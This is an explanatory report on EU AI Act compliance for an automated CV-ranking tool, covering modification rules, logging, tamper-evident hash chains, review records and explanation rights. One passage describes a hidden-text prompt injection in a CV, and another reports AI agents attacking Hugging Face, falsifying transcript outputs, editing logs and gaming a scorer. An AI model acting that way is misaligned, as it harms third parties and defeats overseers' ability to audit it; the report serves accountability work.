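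Annex IV requires the vendor to describe the hardware and software versions, but it does not require a rerun to give the same result. The vendor should therefore save each score when the tool produces it. If the vendor reruns the ranking after the complaint and the bookkeeper comes 205th, the record of 212th place may still be accurate. Several reruns would be more informative. If she came 40th in some of them, the employer would have good reason to distrust the original ranking.

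### When a change needs a new assessment

A substantial modification to the CV tool is by definition one that the vendor did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. The Act treats the modified tool as a new system that needs a new assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

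CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system in place of the original vendor.

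Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off through a menu the vendor supplied. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. Any of these could change who gets shortlisted. CERRE does not settle these cases, because their classification depends largely on which changes were anticipated in the original assessment.

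Vendors therefore have a reason to plan broadly. The CV tool's vendor could write in its file that it will retrain the model every quarter on applications of the same kind, and will release a new version only if accuracy and differences between groups stay within stated limits. Retraining within those limits would not count as a substantial modification. Merely stating that it "may replace the language model" should not have the same effect, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant.

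A vendor could also make many small changes, none of them substantial, that together produce a very different tool. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks for this, but warns that too strict a rule would discourage companies from improving their systems. Despite that risk, the checks seem justified for a hiring tool, because the vendor carries out its own conformity assessment and decides whether a change is substantial. Without the checks, an outsider might look at the accumulated changes only after something had gone wrong. The vendor's list of changes, which Annex IV requires, would be the main evidence.

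Article 96 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems on 19 May 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In June, CERRE reported that the guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation.

### The bought-in model

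The AI company that trained the language model holds much of the information the vendor has to document. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the AI company will provide, so that the vendor can comply fully with the Act. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models. The final text of Article 25(4) expressly names AI models.

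In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a companion to the CERRE paper, Schnurr (2026) proposes information that suppliers might share, including the risks they have found, the type and quality of their training data, the results of bias checks, and conditions under which the model performs worse. A supplier could publish the general information, share sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. Article 25(4) gives no separate legal basis for this last form of disclosure. Schnurr also argues that a supplier may refuse requests for information that the vendor doesn't need for a specific duty under the Act.

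If the vendor rents the model through a cloud service, it may have no contract with the AI company. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. Schnurr recommends passing information along the chain of existing contracts, so the vendor would ask the cloud company, which would ask the AI company. This is more practical than expecting the vendor to negotiate with companies it may not be able to identify, but each company in the chain can delay the answer or leave out details.

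If the vendor instead builds on a finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, and gives it a high-risk purpose, Article 25(2) requires that system's provider to give the vendor documentation and access for testing, unless the provider has ruled out high-risk use.

Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. CERRE considers it unclear whether a supplier that has ruled out high-risk use under Article 25(2) must still provide help under Article 25(4). Schnurr proposes letting suppliers rule out high-risk use in their terms, unless they knew of that use and accepted it. Both papers appeared in a series that received support or input from CERRE's members, including Microsoft, which supplies AI models to other companies. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the proposal favours suppliers and has little support in the text. The European Parliament and Council rewrote both paragraphs in July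 2026 and put an opt-out only in Article 25(2).

An open-source exception means that a company that publishes a tool or component under a free and open-source licence owes the vendor no written agreement. For example, the developer of a free program that extracts text from PDF files need not help document the CV tool. The exception does not apply to general-purpose models, so the developer of an openly licensed language model still has this duty. It is hard to see how this will work when a vendor downloads such a model without contacting its developer. On Schnurr's reading, the developer would owe nothing, because the two have no contract.

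The vendor should get the written agreement before it builds anything. If the AI company's terms forbid use in hiring and the company refuses to make an exception, the vendor needs another model.

### When the supplier updates or retires the model

A supplier that hosts a model can change the model without renaming it. The vendor's records would then show the same model on Monday and Tuesday, even though the CV tool used different weights to score applicants on each day. As the provider, the vendor remains responsible for the tool's compliance.

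The vendor's best protection is a contract that gives it a fixed, dated version of the model, notice of any change and time to test the replacement. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send these notices without being asked, because a vendor can't ask about an update it doesn't know about. The vendor should also save any version identifier the supplier returns with each answer.

The vendor can check for unannounced changes by sending the model the same set of invented CVs every day and comparing the scores. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) mentions earlier work that compared outputs this way to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Because scores can vary without any update, the vendor first has to measure how much they normally vary. A small change to the model may go undetected if the scores stay within that range.

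If the vendor finds a change, it can ask the supplier to restore the old version, or stop using the tool until it has tested the new one. It must also decide whether the update is a substantial modification, even if the supplier did not announce it. An update the vendor did not know about is unlikely to match one it had planned for in detail.

A model's retirement is harder to deal with. The vendor trained the AI company's model further on its own graded examples, and if that version exists only on the AI company's servers, it may disappear along with the original. The vendor would have to train a new model on the same examples, provided it has kept them, and run the old and new models side by side before the old one is gone. Once it is gone, nobody can rerun the bookkeeper's ranking, and the vendor has to rely on the scores and records it saved.

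The vendor can avoid both problems by holding its own copy of the weights, either under a licence that permits this or by using a model whose weights anyone can download. It then decides when the model changes and can keep old versions. But it has to run the model itself, and it may get less help from the developer in documenting how the model was trained.

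## Logging what the system does in use

To show how the bookkeeper came to be 212th, the vendor also needs records made while the tool was running. The AI Act's *Article 12* requires every high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically, in logs, throughout its lifetime.

Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs but, for most systems, does not list what they must contain. The system must record events that help people identify situations that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or could lead to a substantial modification. It must also record what the vendor needs to monitor the system after sale and what the employer needs to monitor it in daily use. The amount of detail must suit the system's intended purpose.

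Only remote biometric identification systems, such as software that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people, have a fixed minimum for what they must log. They must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because the minimum includes input only for matches, an investigator could use these logs to examine a wrongful identification, but not to find out how many wanted people the software had missed.

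### Retention, monitoring and incident reports

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other laws, particularly data protection law, may set a different period. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, reproduces both provisions in its guide to records.

The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so three years after the ranking an inspector could still read how release 4.2 worked but find no record of the people it ranked. A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, links retention to harm instead. If a harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This seems a better rule for hiring, because an employer can't easily give a rejected applicant a job that someone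 else has taken, and discrimination may become visible only over dozens of vacancies.

Logs also supply data for post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the tool still complies with the Act. The vendor might compare average scores before and after each release. If scores for nursing applicants dropped sharply after release 4.2, the vendor would have a reason to investigate. Where relevant, the analysis must cover how the tool interacts with other AI systems, such as one that uses its scores to schedule interviews.

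Article 73 requires the vendor to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a release that systematically marked down women could qualify. According to AESIA, Article 26(5) means that the employer, as deployer, should identify serious incidents during use, inform the vendor and interrupt the system. Without logs, the vendor might be able to report that something went wrong, but not which release caused it or how many applicants it affected.

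### Standards and guides on what to log

The standards bodies are writing two standards on logging. ISO/IEC 24970 contains the international technical rules, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps its requirements to the Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

Neither standard is ready for a vendor to rely on. The international standard had reached its final draft by June 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page of the German standards body, now numbers it ISO/IEC 24970:2026 but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN put prEN 18229-1 out for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish it a year later. In July, Luxembourg's standards body still listed both as under development (Portail Qualité, *AI Act and Standardization*, 2026).

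According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission still has to review the European standard against the Act after publication, before having it cited in the Official Journal. If this takes as long as it did for the quality management standard, the logging standard would take effect around August 2027, a few months before the CV tool's duties begin in December.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft circulated for comment, lists a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level as possible parts of a log entry. Providers choose which events to log according to risk. The draft names ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight as occasions for logging, with examples such as unusual input, drift in the model's behaviour and signs of bias. According to the draft, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

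Under this draft, the vendor has to justify its choice of events to log in the technical documentation and specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of memory for the log. If a CV tool keeps ranking applicants when its log is full, nobody can trace those rankings, but stopping the tool delays the employer's hiring.

*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, summarises the information that the draft requires. Much of it concerns errors, including error codes, failed operations, repeated attempts and recovery steps. But the bookkeeper's ranking involved no error of this kind. The draft also requires providers to log events related to inputs and outputs, so a vendor could not record only failures. Even so, a log designed mainly for repairing software may contain little that helps an applicant.

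CEN's definition of traceability under Article 12 is similarly narrow. An authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition does not mention the employer or the person ranked. A vendor might meet it by logging the release number and the type of vacancy, without logging the bookkeeper's score.

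AESIA's guide suggests 19 kinds of content for a log record, including the model version, the settings, the input and its source, and the output. For a system that helps choose staff for promotion, it proposes recording each candidate's profile and scores, the assessors' comments, the final decision and the reasons for it. It also advises companies to review their measures against each risk and decide whether each measure needs a log entry to prove that it worked.

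A vendor can also adopt a published format. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) surveyed more than 25 formats and found none that combined information about the model, the rules applied, the other systems involved and the human oversight. It proposes one with ten required fields, including a decision number, the output, the time and whether a person overrode the output. The proposed format has three levels of detail, ranging from about 200 bytes to about 20 kilobytes per decision.

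Solozobov designed these levels for systems that decide so quickly that full records would slow them down. Hiring doesn't have this problem. At 20 kilobytes each, records for the employer's 20,000 applications would take up only 400 megabytes a year, so the vendor can't plausibly blame storage costs for a sparse log.

### A record for one application

Using fields from AESIA's list and Solozobov's format, the vendor might log the scoring of the bookkeeper's CV like this.

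| Field | Entry | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 | Whether neighbouring records are missing |
| Time | 14 April 2026, 09:42:07 UTC | The order of events |
| Event | Application scored | What the tool was doing |
| Started by | Recruiter R-07, vacancy V-512 | Who used the tool, and for which job |
| Applicant | A-1093 | Which entry in the employer's records belongs to her |
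| CV file | Fingerprint of the file | Whether a CV produced later is the one she sent |
| Extracted text | Fingerprint, with the text stored separately | What the model received |
| Job advert | Version 2 | Which requirements applied |
| Release | 4.2 | Which model, instructions and settings produced the score |
| Score | 61 out of 100 | The output at the time |
| Warnings | None | Whether the tool had detected a problem |
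| Previous hash, current hash | Two short strings | Whether anyone has altered the log |

The record has two fingerprints because the model scores text that software extracts from the CV file, not the file itself. The bookkeeper probably still has her CV, and matching it to the first fingerprint can prove that the tool received that file. The second fingerprint identifies the extracted text. If the software scrambled a two-column layout and mixed up her jobs and dates, the model scored a text that she never wrote. An investigator could discover this by reading the stored text, without knowing anything about the model.

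The bookkeeper's rank belongs in a separate record, because the tool can calculate it only after scoring all 260 applicants. That record should contain every score and the release that produced it. If the vendor installed release 4.3 when the tool was halfway through the applications, one model would have scored 130 applicants and another the rest, so the ranking would compare scores that might not mean the same thing. Nobody could tell from the bookkeeper's own record that two models had been used.

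### Detecting changes to the log

After the complaint, an employee with access to the log could change the bookkeeper's score from 61 to 41 to make her rejection look more reasonable. Solozobov reads Article 12 as requiring tamper resistance, but the Article doesn't mention it. A vendor that wants others to trust its log should make it tamper-resistant anyway.

A common method is a hash chain. A hash is a fingerprint of the kind engineers use to identify files, and each record in the chain gets one by this rule:

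h_i = H(h_(i-1), r_i)

Here r_i is the record, h_(i-1) is the hash of the record before it, and H is the function that computes the new hash. So each hash depends on its own record and, through the previous hash, on every earlier record.

In a log of three records, the system computes the hash h_1 from a fixed starting value and the record r_1, then h_2 from h_1 and r_2, then h_3 from h_2 and r_3. If someone later changes the score in r_2, an auditor who repeats the calculation will get an h_2 that differs from the one in the log, and therefore a different h_3 as well.

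To hide the change, the employee would have to replace h_2 and every hash after it, which someone who controls the whole log can do in seconds. The vendor should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider, for example by sending it to the employer every night. If anyone then changes or deletes records made before that hash was sent, the chain will no longer match the employer's copy. Records made after the last copy are not protected, because someone could cut them off the end of the chain and leave the rest consistent.

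The hash chain covers only what the system logged. If a programmer switched off logging for one vacancy, the log would have no record of those applicants, and the hashes of the entries before and after the gap would still match. A count from another source can reveal such a gap. For example, if the employer received 260 applications and the log contains 258 scores, two scores are missing.

False entries are harder to find. If a bug made the system write "release 4.2" while release 4.1 was running, the chain would preserve the mistake. An intruder who takes over the computer can also add false records from then on. Solozobov notes that a well-known 1999 design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey has this limit. The design exposes changes to entries written before the intrusion, but can't stop the intruder from deleting them or adding new ones.

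### Personal data

The most complete log would contain the full text of every CV, and anyone who stole it would get the job histories of 20,000 people a year. Data protection law requires companies to hold only the personal data they need. Solozobov recommends storing hashes in place of personal data and thinks this meets that requirement.

Hashing on its own doesn't hide entries with few possible values. If the log contains a hash of "career gap: yes", anyone can hash "career gap: yes" and "career gap: no" and see which one matches. The vendor can prevent this by adding a secret random value before hashing. A hash also can't be turned back into a CV, so an auditor who wants to rescore old applications without their career gaps needs the original text.

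Deleting a whole record would break the chain, so a reasonable compromise is to keep the text in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. The vendor can then delete the text when its retention period ends. AESIA advises that somebody authorise and document every deletion, and that companies keep records involved in legal proceedings until they receive permission to delete them. In the bookkeeper's case, the employer and the vendor should keep the records of all 260 applicants, because her rank depends on the other 259 scores.

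Some monitoring requires more personal data than the tool would otherwise use. AESIA suggests automatic alerts when a system frequently promotes people of one gender or ethnic group. Such an alert requires data on employees' gender or ethnicity, which a company may have deliberately avoided collecting.

### Divided logs and missing reviewers

If the vendor runs the CV tool as an online service, it holds the scoring records. The employer's recruitment software records which applicants the recruiters opened, invited and rejected. Articles 19 and 26(6) require each company to keep the logs it controls, but do not require the two sets of logs to be compatible. If the two companies number applications differently, nobody can match a score to a rejection. If one logs in UTC and the other in local time without saying so, the combined history may show a recruiter rejecting the bookkeeper before the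 tool had scored her.

The contract should therefore set a shared application number, time format and retention period. It should also require the employer to send the vendor the recruiters' final decisions, because Article 72 mentions only data that deployers "may" provide.

Even a combined log can leave out what the recruiter did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures arise in the interaction between people and software, for example when it is unclear who is responsible or when nobody carries out the planned review. Logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss such failures. The paper proposes recording when authority passes between a person and the system, when a person was supposed to check the output, and who was responsible for the final decision. Its example is an invented hiring process, so it doesn't establish how often logs have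 this gap.

According to the paper, logs without this information are insufficient under Article 12. The text gives that reading some support, since the logs must help the employer monitor the tool, which it can hardly do without knowing whether recruiters review the rankings. But the legislators expressly required biometric identification systems to log who verifies the results, and imposed no such rule on hiring tools. Either way, the employer has a practical reason to record reviews, because it must assign competent people to oversee the tool and can't show that they oversaw it without records.

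Logging overrides alone would not be enough. Solozobov's format requires the log to record whether a person overrode the output and, if so, who, when and why. If one recruiter read all 260 applications and agreed with the tool, and another read the first 30 and stopped, the bookkeeper's entry would be "no override" in both cases.

The employer can tell the two recruiters apart only by recording which applications each one opened. CEN's draft allows this because its definition of an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen, so "rejected without being opened" could be a log entry. But opening an application doesn't prove that the recruiter read it. The employer could measure how long each CV stays on the screen, but that would be close surveillance of its staff.

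It may also be unclear whether the recruiter could have intervened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a list of actions can't settle this, however well protected it is. The record must also show what authority the person held and how much time she had. Suppose the recruitment software emailed rejections an hour after the ranking, and the recruiter first opened the ranking the next morning. The log of her actions would show a review, although it was too late to change the outcome for the bookkeeper. Janssen has designed an experiment to test his argument on panels of experts but has not reported results, though the argument is convincing without them for a case this simple.

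### Chains of actions by AI agents

The CV tool performs the same steps for every applicant, whereas an AI agent chooses its steps as it goes and carries them out by calling other programs, known as tools. Suppose the employer replaces the CV tool with an agent that reads applications, looks up former employers online, asks a second agent to check qualifications and emails the best candidates. One record per applicant is no longer enough, because the result depends on a series of actions that nobody planned.

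Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how such agents get permission to act. They divide the chain of authority into five layers: the person who requests the work, the organisation that sets up the agent, the main agent, any agents it delegates to, and the tool that performs the action. Each tool call should be traceable to a person and stay within what that person delegated, and the person should be able to contest it afterwards. They conclude that few documented deployments reliably meet all these requirements.

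A record of authority doesn't explain every action. An applicant might use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in her CV telling the agent to invite her to an interview. If the agent follows it, the record of authority will look normal, because the employer allowed the agent to send invitations. An investigator also needs to see that the instruction came from the CV and not from a recruiter. Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish the path of authority from the path of information, and want systems to check both before each tool call.

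Tracing information is especially difficult when several agents are involved. In an example from Janssen, one agent reads confidential files about a business deal, and another sends messages to a trading desk. An ordinary log shows two permitted actions. The company has breached its rules only if information from the files reached the desk, and the log can't show whether it did unless it links each message to its sources. If an agent summarises the files, that link may disappear.

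### Reconstructing an incident from agents' records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

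The investigators could establish from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. They could also put the main events in order and estimate how much of the communication was about the attack. Few companies keep records this detailed, and an ordinary log of inputs and outputs would probably not have been enough to reach these findings.

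Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the timestamps in their charts and warned of small errors. They could not explain why many transcripts stopped early on 12 July. The investigators also first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it usually referred to an agent. That mistake would have been less likely if the system had given each agent a permanent number and attached it to every message.

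The records were also incomplete. Agents had communicated through other channels, and the data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. After the investigators used their second report to OpenAI to point out gaps in the data, the company gave them a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI also set the investigation period, which ended on 13 July. The compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after that date and was outside the scope, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in his summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

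In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, parts of a command's output were deliberately wrong from the moment the system recorded them. In one example from Greenblatt, the command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small tests and easy to notice, so they may have missed subtler ones.

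The investigators also looked for later edits and found changes in some action logs. The transcripts did not come from those logs, and the investigators saw no successful edit to the transcripts' source for 7 to 13 July. A hash chain could have provided stronger evidence of whether the source had been edited, but it would have included the false outputs like any other record.

Finally, there was too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. When they sorted the messages by topic, their software was poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs, so they merged the two categories. An auditor could check a year of the CV tool's scores in a spreadsheet. If the employer switched to agents, the auditor might have to rely on AI to read the logs,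 and would then need to check a sample of its findings by hand.

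## Explaining how a decision was reached

The log shows that release 4.2 gave the bookkeeper's CV 61 points out of 100, but not why. EU law requires companies to explain such results under two articles of the AI Act and under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law.

### Who owes an explanation to whom

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the vendor to design the tool so that the employer can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The vendor must also supply instructions that include, where applicable, information for explaining that output. The instructions for the CV tool might explain that a score of 61 doesn't mean a 61% chance that the applicant would do the job well. They might also warn that recruiters can compare scores only within one vacancy, and that a difference of three points is no larger than the normal variation between reruns.

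Article 86 entitles the applicant to a clear explanation from the employer of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

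The employer can explain the tool's role without understanding the model. It could tell the bookkeeper that software scored all 260 applications, that a recruiter opened the first 30, and that nobody opened hers. An inspector can check this against the logs, and it probably gives her more to contest than an explanation of how the model works. The "main elements" are harder to explain, because the wording could mean only her rank and the cut-off, or could also include the features of her CV that put her in 212th place.

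For the second reading, the employer depends on the vendor, and the vendor depends on the AI company. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical recruitment system that uses another company's language model. They found that when the vendor lacks technical information about the model, the employer may struggle to oversee the system, and the applicant bears the consequences. An openly available model removes the secrecy, but it is still hard to understand what the model does.

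The right to an explanation in Article 86 seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is outside the three sections of the Act that the Omnibus postponed. But the rule that makes a hiring tool high-risk is in a postponed section, so an employer could argue that no system is high-risk under Annex III before December 2027. Some people who apply for jobs after that date may also lack the right, because designs sold before it are exempt. Member States can give workers stronger rights under Article 2(11) of the amended text marked up by Osborne Clarke.

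Until then, an applicant's best basis for demanding an explanation is the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves almost entirely intact. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human took part, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has interpreted the GDPR provisions in two cases about credit scores.

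### When a score is itself a decision

The first case, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

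If that were right, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain, and the lender would have had no information about how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court rejected this reading and held that the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

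The GDPR prohibits automated decisions of this kind in principle, even if nobody complains, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision.

An employer that reads only the top 30 of 260 applications draws strongly on the ranking. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so the bookkeeper has a good argument that her score was an automated decision. The employer might answer that SCHUFA concerned a separate company with its own scoring business, whereas the vendor only runs software on the employer's behalf. That difference would affect which company must answer her more than whether any company must. If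 the recruiter had read all 260 applications and treated the score as one factor among several, the bookkeeper's argument would be much weaker, and she would need to rely on Article 86.

### What counts as an explanation

In the second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again.

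The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the company's answer.

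The CJEU instead held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company can't refuse to explain on the ground that its method is too complicated. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

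The word "actually" matters for the CV tool. If the employer reruns the ranking and the bookkeeper comes 205th, it still has to explain the 212th place that it acted on. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain any difference that the national court found between the result it had communicated to CK and the assessment that led to the refusal. An employer that doesn't know which release produced a score can't reliably explain what it actually applied.

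Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information contains other people's personal data.

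So the vendor could not protect its scoring instructions merely by calling them a trade secret. An authority might read them in full and let the bookkeeper see a short description. This is a sensible compromise, although she has to trust the authority to notice if the description is misleading. It also works only if the employer can obtain the instructions from the vendor, so their contract should give the employer that right.

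### A score simple enough to read

A score is easiest to explain when it comes from a model whose rule a person can follow. Suppose the vendor had sold a scorecard instead of a language model. Every applicant starts with 20 points and gains or loses points for four features. The bookkeeper again gets 61, and the applicant in 30th place, the last whose application a recruiter reads, gets 86.

| Feature | Points | Her CV | Her points | Average of all 260 |
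|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience, up to 10 | +4 each | 6 | 24 | 7.5 |
| Bookkeeping certificate | +15 | Yes | 15 | 80% have one |
| Programs named in the advert, out of 5 | +3 each | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Years out of work | −5 each | 2 | −10 | 0.4 |
| Total with the 20 starting points | | | 61 | 72 |

The employer could send the bookkeeper this table, and she could check the arithmetic herself. She would also learn that she lost 10 points for the two years she spent caring for her father. Because the table is the model itself, no one needs a separate method to explain the score or has to check whether the explanation matches the model.

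In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Her paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, observes that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured features. It also argues that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases.

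Her point about accuracy only partly applies to CVs, because they are free text and someone first has to turn them into features. Older screening programs counted weighted keywords, which Punzi and colleagues describe as comparatively transparent but poor at capturing meaning. Such a program might give no credit to an applicant who "kept the accounts of a small charity" if the advert asked for "bookkeeping". A vendor could instead use a language model only to extract the four features, and a scorecard to add them up. Recruiters could then check the extracted features against the CV, although the tool would ignore anything the scorecard left out.

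### Dividing the score among its causes

A vendor that keeps the complex model can calculate an explanation after a decision is made, called a post-hoc explanation. One common kind, feature attribution, divides the difference between a person's score and an average score among the features of her application.

Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. To apply it to a score, imagine revealing the bookkeeper's features one at a time. Before anything is known about her, the best estimate of her score is the average, 72. Each feature revealed changes the estimate, and the last one brings it to 61. A feature's Shapley value is the change it causes, averaged over every possible order of revealing the features:

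φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features already revealed, and v(S) is the expected score when those features have the bookkeeper's values and the rest vary as they do among the other applicants. The sum covers every set S that excludes feature i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

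For the scorecard, the order makes no difference. If the gap comes first, the calculation replaces the average of 0.4 years out of work with her 2 years, and the estimate falls by 5 × 1.6 = 8 points, from 72 to 64. If her experience comes first, the estimate has already fallen to 66, and the gap lowers it by the same 8 points to 58. For any linear score, the formula therefore reduces to

φ_i = w_i (x_i − E[x_i])

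where w_i is the number of points per unit, x_i is her value and E[x_i] is the average. The results depend on whose average the vendor uses.

| Feature | Compared with all 260 applicants | Compared with the top 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 4 × (6 − 7.5) = −6 | 4 × (6 − 9.5) = −14 |
| Certificate | 15 × (1 − 0.8) = +3 | 15 × (1 − 1) = 0 |
| Programs | 3 × (4 − 4) = 0 | 3 × (4 − 5) = −3 |
| Years out of work | −5 × (2 − 0.4) = −8 | −5 × (2 − 0) = −10 |
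| Sum | −11, from 72 to 61 | −27, from 88 to 61 |

The main reason for her low score is the career gap when she is compared with all the applicants, but her lack of experience when she is compared with those the recruiter read. Both explanations are correct, and both use the same rule.

In a language model the order does matter, because the effect of one sentence can depend on the others. A CV of 400 words has 2 to the power of 400 possible subsets, so software has to estimate the values from a sample. It also needs a rule for handling missing words. If the software deletes the line "2021–2023: caring for my father", the dates around it still reveal the gap, and the model may mark down an unexplained gap more heavily than an explained one. The calculation could then show that the line raised her score, although the gap itself lowered it.

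### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an application that would have altered the outcome. For the bookkeeper, this means finding the CV closest to hers that scores at least 86.

On the scorecard, removing only the gap would have raised her score from 61 to 71, which is still too low for the shortlist. With ten years of experience and no gap, she would have scored 87. With nine years, all five programs and no gap, she would have scored exactly 86. The person who writes the explanation has to decide which of the last two changes is smaller, and that depends on whether they count learning a program as more or less than working another year.

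The search also shows that nobody with a two-year gap could have reached the shortlist for this vacancy, which is easy to miss in the attributions. An applicant with ten years of experience, a certificate and all five programs scores 90, and the gap reduces this to 80. The bookkeeper can't undo the gap, so this is useless as advice, but it may be valuable as grounds for a complaint, especially if most of the people who take such breaks to care for relatives are women.

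The vendor can also look for counterfactuals with a language model by editing the CV and scoring it again. Suppose it replaces the gap with two more years in her previous job and the score rises from 61 to 70. The vendor should check that the rise exceeds the usual variation between reruns. Because the edit also added experience, it should score another version that fills the gap without adding any, for example by moving the dates of her earlier jobs. These tests require the vendor to have kept release 4.2 in working order.

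This approach closely fits the CJEU's suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and it tests the model directly instead of approximating it. But it reveals only the effects of factors that someone thinks to test. If the model also marked the bookkeeper down for her postcode, testing the gap would not reveal it.

### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2022 paper by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues, compared six post-hoc explanation methods on four data sets. For the same prediction, the methods often differed on which features were most important, how those features ranked, or whether a feature had raised or lowered the result. Most of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the paper had encountered such conflicts in their work. They had no principled way to resolve them and tended to rely on rules of thumb, such as preferring the method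 they knew best.

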